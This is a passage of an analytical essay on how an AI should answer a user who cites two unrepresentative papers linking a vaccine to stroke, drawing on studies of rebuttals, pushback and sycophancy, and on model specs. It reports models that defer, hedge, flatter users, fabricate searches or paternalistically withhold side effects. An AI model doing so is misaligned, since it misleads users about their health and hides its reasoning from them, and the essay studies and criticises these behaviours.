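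Compared with debates without that kind of rebuttal, correcting the facts improved people's intentions by 0.33 and exposing the technique improved them by 0.31, on a scale like Cohen's d. The effects on attitudes were 0.21 and 0.31, respectively. Doing both was not clearly better than doing either one. Even with a rebuttal, most debates left people somewhat less favourable than before.

Only one of the six experiments involved cherry-picking. It had 148 participants, and the speaker, who argued against climate action, also cited fake experts. Exposing the speaker's techniques protected participants' attitudes, but there was no evidence that correcting the facts did. Neither approach changed participants' intentions, but the speaker hadn't reduced them. The experiment is therefore weak support for telling someone that their evidence is cherry-picked.

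The advocate's tone may matter too. In another of the experiments, the technique rebuttal ended by calling the opponent's claims untenable. The rebuttal had no detectable effect, and readers rated the advocate's character more negatively than in the other versions. Schmid and Betsch suspected the ending was too dismissive and changed it.

Cranky Uncle's *Which counters misinformation better* describes a later experiment that found an advantage in explaining the misleading technique. The experiment used Instagram posts about the "plant food" climate myth. Explaining the faulty logic worked whether it came before or after the myth. Facts worked just as well after the myth, but had no effect when the myth followed them. *A technocognitive approach to detecting fallacies in climate misinformation* cites the same pattern. An AI replies after the woman has read her papers, so facts should help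 at first. But she may later return to a website about V's dangers, and also knowing why a handful of alarming studies can mislead may protect her better then.

In these experiments, the audience saw someone else's argument rebutted. If the AI told the woman she had cherry-picked, it would be accusing her directly, and probably wrongly. It can instead say that a search for "vaccine V stroke" tends to return the papers that found a link.

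Pointing out the cherry-picking also doesn't show whether V is safe, because people can cherry-pick evidence for a true conclusion. The AI still needs to report the other results and explain why these two papers differ from them.

### Absolute risks and uncertainty

In 1995, British regulators warned that a new generation of contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. This was true, but the increase was from about 1 woman in 7,000 to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

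The woman's first paper found 50% more strokes after V, which also sounds alarming. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people her age have a stroke in any three-week period, which is close to the rate in the 2023 booster data. A 50% increase would mean 10 extra strokes per 100,000 people vaccinated. She might still think that was too many, but she could now compare it with the risk of the disease.

An honest answer should also include how uncertain these numbers are. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people on whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust. It did so only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of numbers. "Between 19 and 21 in 100,000" is therefore likely to work better than "some uncertainty remains", and it is also more informative.

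Hedging may not weaken a short correction much. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021), 2,228 people who said they would share a false story received corrections that were direct or hedged, and simple or detailed. These differences had minimal effect. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* compared corrections that stated the myth first, stated the fact first or gave only facts, and also found little difference. But the corrections in both studies were easy to notice, whereas a correction within an AI's reply often is not.

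### When readers miss the disagreement

The October 2026 study *Pushback in a Haystack* examined how models disagree with users and whether readers notice. The researchers took 179 multiple-choice questions from a test of academic knowledge and turned each into three false statements and one true one. They gave the statements to seven models in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. The models were GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and five open models (two versions of Qwen 3.5, Mistral Small 4, Gemma 4 E4B and Aya Expanse 32B).

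In some prompts, a user asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or study resources on it, or a professor asked for academic papers. Some of these prompts also included a source for the statement, such as a textbook, a friend or the professor's own research.

Most of the models objected to false statements less often when the user wanted help finding information than when the user asked directly. They objected less to a statement from a textbook than to one from a friend. When they did object, they tended to refute professors outright less often than they did students.

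Across the student and professor prompts, 65.3% of replies contained some pushback. Overall, 29.4% of replies mixed pushback with praise or agreement, usually with the agreement first. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60.1% of its replies. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most replies that pushed back did so only indirectly, for example by calling a false statement controversial. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which two or three were pushback.

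The researchers then showed real replies to 300 paid participants, 100 for each of English, German and Chinese. Participants rated the accuracy of five false statements, read a reply about each statement and rated the statement again. To disguise the study's purpose, the researchers asked them to pick out the best search terms in each reply. They randomly assigned each person to one kind of reply: agreement, agreement followed by indirect pushback, indirect pushback alone or explicit refutation.

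This is how often participants rated the false statements as inaccurate after reading the replies:

| Language | Indirect pushback alone | Explicit refutation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 28.7% | 46.7% |
| German | 28.6% | 43.8% |

For English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably shifted beliefs towards the truth. Even then, in more than half of their ratings, they didn't call the false statement inaccurate.

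The Chinese speakers responded differently. Only replies that agreed first and then objected indirectly significantly changed their beliefs. Chinese speakers may be more used to noticing indirect disagreement, but those in the study were also more educated than the other groups and saw a different set of statements. The difference could also be due to chance, since only about 25 people per language saw each kind of reply.

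The small groups also make the 18-point difference among English speakers imprecise. If every rating were independent, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 30 points. The real uncertainty is larger because each person gave five ratings.

Given these results, an AI should not supply context without a verdict. If it only lists studies on both sides of the V question, it disagrees with the woman even less clearly than the indirect replies did. She could read the whole answer and think that the AI had confirmed her view.

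The results may not fully apply to the woman's case, though. She asks whether the AI agrees with her, so she will be looking for its answer, while the participants were looking for search terms. Their statements were also false, so a model could call them incorrect. It can't call her papers' findings incorrect, only the conclusion that V causes strokes.

The researchers considered testing replies that mixed agreement with explicit refutation, but found too few examples. Those replies come closest to a good contextualizing answer, which accepts the finding and clearly rejects the conclusion. We don't know how readers would respond to them.

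Getting models to object more often may be fairly easy. When the researchers made replies begin with "Wait a minute", the models pushed back more, and in English some did so as often as when the user had asked directly. But this also led the models to object to some true statements.

### A sample answer

Suppose the AI has searched the literature and found a systematic review of all 40 studies. It could reply to the woman in about 250 words:

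| Sentence | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "Both papers do report a link between V and stroke, but the research as a whole points the other way." | Confirms the finding and gives the verdict in one sentence, so she can't read the first without the second. |
| "I searched for every study of V and stroke, whatever it found, and there are 40: your two, and 38 that found no rise." | Describes the search and gives the weight of the evidence. |
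| "Luck could explain the difference, because 40 studies of a harmless vaccine would produce two or more false alarms about a quarter of the time." | Gives a reason why her papers differ, without accusing her of cherry-picking. |
| "In any three weeks, about 20 in every 100,000 people your age have a stroke; your first paper suggests 30 after V, while the other studies together suggest between 19 and 21." | Turns "50% more" into an absolute risk and gives a range for the estimate. |
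| "The 300 deaths are unconfirmed reports, and about 3,800 of the 10 million people who had V would have died that week anyway, so the count isn't a sign of extra deaths, though it can't rule them out." | Supplies the missing comparison without treating the low count as proof that V is safe. |
| "I'm fairly confident that V doesn't cause a meaningful number of strokes, but the studies may share a flaw: people often put off a shot when they're ill, which can make a vaccine look safer than it is." | States the AI's confidence and gives a specific reason for doubt. |
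| "A large study that avoided this problem and still found more strokes would change my mind." | Says what would change the conclusion, so she can look for it. |
| "The strongest evidence for a link is your first paper, and the strongest against it is a review of all 40 studies; I've linked both." | Lets her check the AI's account against the best case for each side. |
| "Whether to have V is up to you, and it also depends on how dangerous the disease is for you, which I can go through next." | Leaves the decision to her and mentions something the answer hasn't covered. |

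The answer doesn't urge her to have the shot. In the "Just the Facts" experiments, AI changed people's beliefs roughly as much when told only to inform them as when told to persuade them.

### If the user is a specialist

Suppose the woman is a stroke neurologist. The AI can skip explaining what a death report is and use more technical language, but its conclusion should be just as clear. This takes some care, since models tend to refute professors less directly than they refute students.

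She will probably want to see the estimates and their confidence intervals. The ratio is 1.5 in her first paper and 1.0 in the other studies combined. If the AI weights each estimate by its precision, adding her paper moves the combined ratio only from 1.00 to 1.01. If her second paper found the same result as the first, adding both would give 1.02.

She may also object to the other studies' method, for example because they relied on billing codes, which often record an old stroke as if it were new. The AI should work out how much this matters. If half of the recorded strokes were old ones that V couldn't have caused, a true increase of 50% would look like 25%. The other studies rule out anything above 5%, so this flaw couldn't hide the effect in her paper. It could hide a true increase of up to 10%, and the AI should widen its range to include that.

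The AI doesn't need to verify that she is a neurologist to do any of this. Its reasoning would be the same if an anonymous user made the objection.

### If her paper is the best available

Now suppose the AI reads the papers more closely and finds that her first one is the best study of V. It compared people with themselves at different times. The other 38 studies compared vaccinated people with unvaccinated people, who were sicker to begin with. When the data from her paper were analyzed that way, the rise in strokes disappeared. This suggests that the usual method hides a real harm.

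The AI should now give her a different answer. It could say that the best available study suggests V raises the risk of stroke by about 10 per 100,000 people in the three weeks after the shot, though the true figure could be as low as 2 or as high as 21. It should still mention the other 38 studies and explain why their agreement is weak evidence. It should also say that a single study with such a wide range needs confirming, preferably by different researchers using other records.

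This still wouldn't settle whether she should have the shot. If V prevented 100 deaths for every 100,000 people her age, she might accept 10 extra strokes, but she probably wouldn't if it prevented only two deaths.

### Who checks the AI's selection

An AI that summarises 40 studies in 250 words has to leave out most of the evidence. This makes its answer selective only if it favoured evidence for one side. A sceptical user may suspect that it did, and she can't see how it chose, so she needs some way to check.

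The AI can state its search terms, where it looked, how many studies it found, and why it excluded any. The terms should be neutral, such as "vaccine V stroke risk" rather than "vaccine V safe". Relying on a systematic review is better still, because it leaves the AI fewer choices to make.

Linking the strongest contrary study also helps, and probably makes the AI only slightly less persuasive. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated their belief in science claims that someone disputed. Their average belief was 5.94 when that person had relevant expertise and 6.24 when they didn't, an effect of only 0.14 on Cohen's scale. An AI that hid good contrary evidence to protect its conclusion would gain little, and would lose the user's trust if she found out.

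Persuasiveness is not a good check on whether an answer is right. In *Beyond Detection* (2025), an AI system that retrieved and debated evidence wrote explanations as persuasive as experts' fact-checks when it reached the right verdict. But GPT-4o was about as good at arguing for conspiracy theories as against them.

Developers can run a stricter test by reversing the case. They could give the AI a literature in which 38 studies found that a vaccine causes strokes and two didn't, then have a user paste in only those two. If the AI supplies the other 38 as readily as it supplied the reassuring studies for V, it is probably following the evidence. They could also reorder the search results to see whether the AI's conclusion changes.

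An AI can also describe a search it never ran. If a chatbot displays its actual queries and the full list of results, the woman can check the search, even if she opens only a few of the papers.

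## Respect, condescension and the limits of persuasion

A model can answer the woman's question about vaccine V accurately, link every study and still insult her. It can also be so careful of her feelings that she never learns what the studies found. Some of the unease about AI models correcting people is about users being talked down to or managed, and better statistics won't remove that unease.

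### What makes a reply condescending

To condescend to someone is to treat them as less able to weigh reasons than they are. Disagreeing with the woman isn't condescending. A model that tells her, "No, the research as a whole doesn't show that V causes strokes, and here is why," treats her as someone who can follow the reasons and might accept them. Bluntness concerns how gently someone makes a point. A surgeon who tells a colleague "you've misread the scan" is being blunt but still treating the colleague as an equal.

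A polite reply can be much worse. "It's wonderful that you're taking an interest in the science! Studies can be confusing, so it's best to ask your doctor" assumes that an explanation would be wasted on her. Deferring can be condescending too. If an AI concludes that V doesn't cause strokes but agrees with her because the truth might upset her, it decides for her that she can't cope with an argument.

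Telling her about 38 studies she hasn't seen fills a gap in knowledge that anybody might have, and doesn't question her ability. Deciding how much to explain is harder, because it's usually unclear what she already understands. A definition of "confidence interval" might help her and irritate a stroke neurologist. But a reader can skip a definition she doesn't need, whereas she may never know that a model left out its reasons as too difficult for her. So it makes sense to keep the definitions short and always give the reasons.

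The philosopher Miranda Fricker described a related wrong, testimonial injustice, in her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*. It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker less credibility than she deserves because of a prejudice about people like her. In one of Fricker's examples, from *The Talented Mr. Ripley*, Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Ripley has killed her partner, but the dead man's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition and never considers her evidence.

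If the woman says she had a bad headache for two days after an earlier dose of V, she is the best witness to it. A model that doubted her because she is 70, or because it associates worries about vaccines with cranks, would be doing what the father did. Rejecting her conclusion because of the other 38 studies is different, since that judgement rests on evidence and would be the same whoever asked. But it would be unjust to reject her papers unread because of who usually sends such papers. Developers could test for this by sending a model the same two papers from users of different ages, politics and spelling ability, and checking whether it engages with them equally.

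### Doing your own research

Vaccine sceptics often urge people to do their own research, and the woman has begun to do so. In his 2022 paper "Do Your Own Research!", the philosopher Neil Levy argued that this usually backfires on questions that need expertise. To weigh a study, a reader has to know which methods are weak and what else researchers have found. Outsiders mostly lack this knowledge and can't easily tell that they lack it, so their research may lead them to reject an expert view that is true for bad reasons. Levy thinks they would more often be right if they took the experts' word. He still sees value in reading the research to understand a subject better, as long as people don't expect to confirm or overturn what the experts think.

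Nathan Ballantyne, Jared Celniker and David Dunning examined the same slogan that year, and part of their concern was overconfidence. In earlier experiments by Carmen Sanchez and Dunning, people learned to diagnose invented diseases from lists of symptoms. They were fairly cautious at first, but after a few cases their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Someone who has read two papers on V might be at that stage. Searching for more information may not help. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in *Nature* that people who searched online to check a false news story became more likely to believe it, especially if the search turned up poor sources.

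Despite how it sounds, Levy's view is condescending only if it underestimates people. Most people, including doctors outside their own field, can't judge a sibling comparison without help, but following an explanation of one is much easier. Levy's argument is therefore a reason for the woman not to rely on her own reading of two papers, but it doesn't justify a model in withholding the other 38.

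To take the experts' word, she also has to work out who the experts are, which is hard when official bodies contradict each other. And by asking a model whether it agrees, she has already sought a second opinion on her own research. Whether that was wise depends on how reliable the model is. A model that told her to stop reading and trust it would be claiming an expert's authority, and its record with scientific evidence is too uneven to justify that.

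### The case for steering people

Epistemic paternalism is steering what a person hears or believes, for that person's own good, without their consent. Alvin Goldman defended some forms of it in a 1991 paper, using the rules of evidence in American courts as an example. A judge can often keep jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes, partly because the jurors may give those crimes too much weight. Under Carnap's requirement of total evidence, jurors should use all the evidence available to them. Goldman pointed out that this doesn't mean the judge should make all the evidence available.

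Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended the idea at book length in 2013. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make predictable mistakes when they weigh certain kinds of evidence.
2. They can't be relied on to correct these mistakes, because they are overconfident and don't think they need help.
3. Somebody else can predict which evidence will mislead them, and can withhold or arrange it so that their beliefs become more accurate.
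4. More accurate beliefs are good for them, and nothing more important counts against interfering.
5. It is therefore sometimes right to interfere without asking.

Suppose V causes a severe allergic reaction in 1 of every 200,000 people, nearly all of whom recover with prompt treatment. A model predicts that the woman will give this risk far too much weight, so the model leaves it out.

The first premise is well supported, since many of Enke's participants ignored evidence they couldn't see. The second is weaker, because a simple reminder cut that neglect by about half, so telling people openly about a mistake can do much to correct it. The model could give her the figure of 1 in 200,000 alongside the risk from the disease.

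The third premise assumes that the one steering judges evidence better than the person being steered. In the test by Igoe and colleagues, every model overreacted to individual pieces of evidence, which is the mistake that steering is meant to protect her from. Courts also have safeguards that a chatbot lacks. The rules of evidence are public, lawyers can argue about an exclusion while the jury is out of the room, and a higher court can reverse it. If a chatbot leaves out the allergic reactions, nobody in the conversation can object.

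Ahlstrom-Vij accepts interference only if the available evidence makes it highly likely that everyone subject to it will end up better informed, and only if moral and practical reasons don't weigh against it. Leaving out the allergic reactions fails the first condition, because some of the people asking about V will have had a severe reaction to another vaccine and need that information.

The objection from autonomy applies even if every user ends up with accurate beliefs. A woman who thinks V is safe because a model controlled what evidence she saw can't defend that belief to her sister, or revise it sensibly if her health changes. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes could reply, with some force, that this is a minor harm if the disease kills many people. But the outcomes can also include lost trust, because users who discover that a model withholds side effects for their own good would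 have reason to doubt its reassurances even when those are complete.

The stakes are higher when one model advises many people. Suppose a million people ask about V, and whoever decides what to leave out has a 1% chance of making a harmful mistake. If 1,000 doctors each decide for 1,000 patients, about ten doctors will mislead 10,000 patients in total, and the other 990 can contradict them. If one model decides for everybody, there is a 1% chance that it misleads all million. The expected number of people misled is the same, but in the bad case no patient has a friend whose doctor told her something different. Doctors' mistakes are correlated too, though, and people can consult more than one model.

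Deferring also does more harm at scale, since a model that always gave in would leave the same million people with the same error. This favours stating the evidence openly over staying silent or steering users, because outsiders can find and report mistakes in an open answer.

### When the user has asked

The woman asked whether the model agrees with her, so it is hard to see how it could be paternalistic for the model to say that it doesn't and explain why. A critic might reply that she agreed to hear an answer but not to the model's choice of facts, and that no model can summarize 40 studies without choosing.

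Choosing which facts to present is paternalistic only if the model picks them for their likely effect on the user rather than their relevance to her question. One test is whether the model could explain the choice to her without defeating its purpose. It could tell her that it left out the small studies because the review already covers them, but telling her that it left out the allergic reactions because it thought they would put her off would defeat the purpose of leaving them out. The distinction matters because a dialogue with an AI can change what people believe.

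The right response to other requests is less clear. Suppose she asks only for a summary of her two papers to send to her family. Refusing until she accepted the model's view of V would be controlling. The model could instead write the summary and add, "38 other studies found no rise, and I can summarize those too." She would still get what she asked for, and she would probably want to know about the other studies. If she had only asked for a spelling check, the added sentence would be harder to justify, though one sentence is a small intrusion when somebody may be about to make a medical decision based on a mistaken belief.

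Consent can also justify telling her less. If she says she wants only the conclusion, giving it to her in one line respects her choice about how to use her attention.

### What respectful conversations achieve

Doctors have developed ways of talking to vaccine-hesitant patients without lecturing them. In motivational interviewing, which began as a treatment for addiction, the doctor builds trust, finds out what matters most to the patient, asks permission before offering information, and accepts that the decision is the patient's. Empathetic refutational interviewing is newer and differs mainly in that it includes refutation. The doctor asks about the patient's concerns, affirms whatever is understandable or partly true in them, explains why the specific misconception is wrong, and then gives the facts about the vaccine.

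*A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* (Fasce, Mustață and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods in Romania, which has some of the lowest vaccination rates in Europe. Ten family doctors had six hours of training in one method, ten had the same amount in the other, and ten had none. In early 2024, the doctors talked to 334 patients who were hesitant about a flu or HPV vaccine. Nurses gave the patients questionnaires before and after these conversations.

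| | No training | Motivational interviewing | Empathetic refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 102 | 127 | 105 |
| Willingness to get vaccinated, before | 5.39 | 5.00 | 4.20 |
| Unadjusted gain in willingness | 0.43 | 1.26 | 1.79 |
| Willingness afterwards, adjusted | 5.46 | 6.06 | 6.24 |
| Unadjusted gain in attitudes to vaccines | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.23 |
| Attitudes afterwards, adjusted | 5.22 | 5.65 | 5.66 |

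The unadjusted gains are large, but the groups started with different scores. Patients of the doctors trained in refutation were the most hesitant at the start, so they had the most room to improve, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, with or without training. In the adjusted rows, which account for starting scores and for patients sharing a doctor, neither method had a statistically significant effect on attitudes, and only empathetic refutation had one on willingness. Its advantage over no training was 0.78 points, down from 1.36 before the adjustment.

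Motivational interviewing did better on bookings, which are more important than attitudes. Half of the patients in the untrained group booked a vaccination. The increase over that group was 34% with motivational interviewing and 28% with empathetic refutation, though the second figure could be due to chance. Fasce and colleagues compared each method with no training on five outcomes, and two of the ten comparisons were significant (p = 0.023 and p = 0.031). Neither would remain significant after a strict correction for ten comparisons. The doctors also chose their own groups, according to which training day they could attend. The methods are promising, but we can't tell from this test how well they work.

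Patients were about equally satisfied in all the groups, including the one whose doctors had learned to refute them. So there was no sign that tactful correction offended people, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

Interviews with the doctors show how a respectful method can go wrong. One doctor trained in motivational interviewing had concluded, "I will not contradict them," and now tells patients that what they say is true before offering another side. A model that picked up this habit would tell the woman she was right about V and then hint that she wasn't. Another doctor, who had six hours of training in empathetic refutation, admitted choosing patients who could hold a discussion, because it is harder with someone who "only knows how to mix sand with cement". That remark is condescending, and the admission also suggests that some doctors did not follow the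 plan to invite the first ten eligible patients.

A chatbot can be trained in the same methods. *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of one called Auricle with 177 adults in Hong Kong who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Most had already had three doses, but people counted as hesitant if they had been vaccinated only because of a mandate. The researchers randomly assigned 91 of them to take an hour-long online lesson each week for five weeks and discuss it with Auricle. The other 86 got weekly messages with links to government websites.

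The main outcome was vaccine hesitancy, measured on a scale from 10 to 50 where higher scores mean less hesitancy. Afterwards, the Auricle group scored 0.7 points higher than the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to 2.5, so the trial found no clear effect. But readiness to have a COVID-19 vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 2.7 to 4.5 in the Auricle group and from 2.4 to 3.1 in the other. The difference between the groups was barely significant (p = 0.048), and six months later the scores were 3.6 and 3.4. Trust in the government's vaccine information followed the same pattern.

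Auricle may not have caused even the short-term gains, because the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of the lessons, one of which was about the government's own efforts. Li and colleagues also report removing "the 30% top outliers" from their outcome data, which makes borderline results less reliable. One participant complained that the conversations were long and repetitive, and seemed stuck in a loop. A current model would converse much better, so the trial provides little evidence of what one could achieve.

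At the end of its weekly conversations, Auricle also asked people how ready they were, and their average answer rose from 6.0 to 7.5. On the researchers' questionnaire, the same group's average rose from 2.7 to 4.5. The timing and perhaps the wording differed, and not everyone finished every lesson, but people may have given the chatbot the answers they thought were expected. A company that judged its health chatbot by what users said in the chat could easily conclude that it was far more persuasive than it was.

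### What warmth costs

A condescending reply can be polite, so training a model to be nicer won't necessarily make it more respectful, and may make it less accurate. In 2025, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five language models to give warmer, more empathetic replies, then tested them on factual and medical questions, false news and conspiracy theories. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals'. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

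Retraining the models to be cold didn't cause a similar loss, which suggests that the warmth was responsible rather than the retraining. The warm models did about as well as before on standard benchmarks, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the problem. The woman is worried and states a mistaken conclusion, much like the users to whom the models gave the most wrong answers. Newer models may do better, but the tension between warmth and accuracy remains. When Pulipaka and colleagues told 2026 models to put accuracy first, the models became less sycophantic and also colder.

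Liao and Sundar found that a friendly manner can also make readers more likely to believe wrong answers. McVerry reports that when they tested ways to check the answers, a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect did not reduce trust by itself. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of the participants who had that option used it. Links to the strongest studies on each side of the V question will therefore do little for a woman who doesn't open them, which is another reason to put the verdict in the text.

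People are better at noticing flattery than at noticing a change of position. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which people discussed self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either kept its view or shifted it towards the user's, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. A chatbot that shifted its view seemed less genuine when it also complimented the user, but people often found it more authentic when its tone was neutral. If a model abandoned the 38 studies in a measured tone, the woman might trust it more. Removing compliments from a model's replies is therefore a poor way to reduce sycophancy, and could make it harder to notice.

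This evidence does not show that a kind answer has to be inaccurate. The Romanian doctors refuted their patients' claims without making the patients less satisfied. But the evidence does suggest that developers should train and test accuracy under emotional pressure separately, instead of assuming that a model that sounds caring is also accurate.

### The rules in force

The first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, was released in May 2024 and included the rule "Don't try to change anyone's mind". In its example, a user insisted that the Earth is flat. The model was supposed to state the scientific consensus once and, if the user persisted, reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs. That reply treats a question of fact as a personal choice. By February 2025, OpenAI had replaced the rule with a principle of seeking the truth together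 with the user, though models were still supposed to avoid steering users in pursuit of an agenda.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. By default, a model should approach questions objectively. Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

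In the new version, OpenAI also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment, risking paternalism or worse" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may raise information or consequences that the user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made.

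Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules, but it sets a strict standard of honesty. Claude must not create a false impression through technically true statements, selective emphasis or misleading implication. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say plainly what it shows, even if this is unwelcome. Anthropic also counts it as a failure if Claude lectures people who haven't asked for ethical guidance or condescends to them about their ability to handle information. Because Claude talks to so many people, it should be wary of promoting its own views and should help users reason for themselves.

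The US government's two principles have a narrower reach, because an executive order of July 2025 applies them only to language models that federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. The principles would cover the woman's conversation if, for example, she were a veteran using a chatbot that the Department of Veterans Affairs had bought.

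| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asks whether V causes strokes | Answer objectively, whatever she seems to want to hear | Say plainly where the evidence points | Answer truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty |
| Leaving out a real side effect would reassure her | Be honest and transparent; the February 2025 version called this lying by omission | Don't mislead by selective emphasis | No specific rule |
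| She asks for the strongest case against V | Allowed, because she asked for it | Allowed, perhaps with a note that it is one-sided | Allowed, because she prompted it |
| She decides to skip V | Raise anything she has overlooked, then leave it to her | Express any concern, then respect her choice | No specific rule |

All three would rule out deferring to her on the facts, and neither company would let a model trick her into getting the shot. They differ more over which of the model's behaviors she can turn off. If she writes, "From now on, just agree with me about V," OpenAI's rule on perspectives lets the model argue her side. Claude could also argue her side as an exercise, but Anthropic's standard wouldn't allow it to tell her sincerely that it agrees.

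The government's principles could instead lead a cautious vendor to train its model to describe the question of V and stroke as contested, pointing out that 2 studies contradict 38. Vaccines are a partisan subject in the United States, and an agency that ends a contract because a model breaks the principles can charge the vendor for removing the model. The principles don't require such an answer. A model can acknowledge uncertainty while saying how small it is, and a false balance would break the rule on truthfulness. But the vendor may care more about how an official would read the answer than about what the principles require.

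Her case is difficult because her premises are true and only her conclusion fails, and this is where the rules are least helpful. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A worked example with two real but unrepresentative papers would be a useful addition to either company's document.

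They also leave open how often a model should repeat itself. Suppose she skips V and returns a week later with a third paper. The model could read it, tell her in a sentence or two whether it changes the conclusion, and go over the other 38 studies again only if she asks. Reciting them all unprompted would be nagging, and ignoring the new paper because she already has an answer would treat her as a nuisance.
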